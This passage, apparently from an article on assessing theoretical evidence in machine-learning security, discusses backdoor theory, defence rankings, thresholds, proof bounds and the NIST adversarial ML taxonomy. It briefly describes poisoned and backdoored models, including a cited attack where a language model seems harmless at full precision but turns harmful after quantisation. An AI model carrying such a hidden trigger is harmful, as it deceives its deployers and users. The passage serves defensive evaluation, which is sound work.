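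If the real data had given 7%, subtracting three points elsewhere would be unwise, because the error might change direction. The margin also depends on the decision. An auditor who accuses a company of training on someone's records needs a margin against underestimating the false positive rate, even though that error makes the company's model look less private than it is. A margin of a few points can't correct for the wrong scaling, as the experiments with poisoned language models show.

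### Matching the evidence to the use

| Use of the theory | Evidence that supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Explaining a mechanism | A convergence theorem, and the same pattern in a real system when the supposed cause changes |
| Ranking defences | The same order on real data, with an attack designed for each defence |
| Setting a numerical threshold | Simulation at the real n and p, and agreement between surrogate and real data at the relevant rate |
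| Issuing a guarantee | A proof with known constants that covers the deployed model and every allowed attack |

Matching the shape of one curve is weak evidence for a mechanism, because different causes can produce the same shape. In the backdoor theory, clean accuracy rises because of a noise floor proportional to κ. An experimenter could test this explanation by training ResNet-18 on different numbers of images and checking whether the rise shrinks as the number grows. Flynn and colleagues solved their equations for four values of κ between 0.2 and 1.1 and found that the alignment with the class mean rises and the trigger alignment peaks in every case. They did not run the corresponding experiment on the network.

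Ranking two defences can require less accuracy than predicting a rate, since an error that affects both equally doesn't change their order. Training both on the same datasets helps because much of the scatter cancels. But errors can affect the two defences differently. In the example with a ±1 factor, Gaussian theory missed the advantage of logistic regression over the squared loss.

A numerical threshold for the attack success rate is only as reliable as the evidence that the theory is accurate at that rate. Agreement at a success rate of 50% does not justify a threshold of 0.1%, and agreement at one κ does not establish accuracy at another.

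No number of simulations can support a guarantee, because they cover only the attacks and datasets simulated. A proof for finite n is also not enough if its bound is too loose. In an appendix, Flynn and colleagues bound the difference between a classifier's average training loss and its average loss on new data. Their bound holds at every n, but it is not useful for CIFAR-10 with their penalty. If pixel values had a variance of only 0.01 and the unspecified constant were 1, the bound would be about 6.7, while a classifier that scores every input zero has a logistic loss of only 0.69.

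The proof also has to apply to the deployed version of the model. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision so that the model can run on phones and other small devices. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can introduce new weaknesses, and cite an attack in which a language model appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation. A certificate for the original weights therefore doesn't cover the quantised model unless the proof accounts for rounding.

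### What official guidance covers

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives no rule for deciding when theoretical evidence is good enough to act on. It deliberately excludes how organisations should make decisions based on evidence about attacks and mitigations, and it does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. The guidance is also voluntary.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that many mitigations are supported by experiments but have no provable guarantees. They call the results on certified defences against poisoning encouraging, but say that researchers need to extend them to more general data distributions and more complex models. The procedure above is meant to find both of these gaps.

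Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical limits on mitigations. According to one result, if a language model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. They conclude that testing before deployment is still useful because it can make attacks harder, but that organisations may need other measures too. As with the concentration theorems, an assessor must still find out how much effort such an attack would take in practice.

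Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that NIST wants developers to test new mitigations adversarially to see how well they withstand unforeseen attacks. NIST acknowledges that these tests are often difficult and slow, which makes evaluations less rigorous, and calls for standardised benchmarks.
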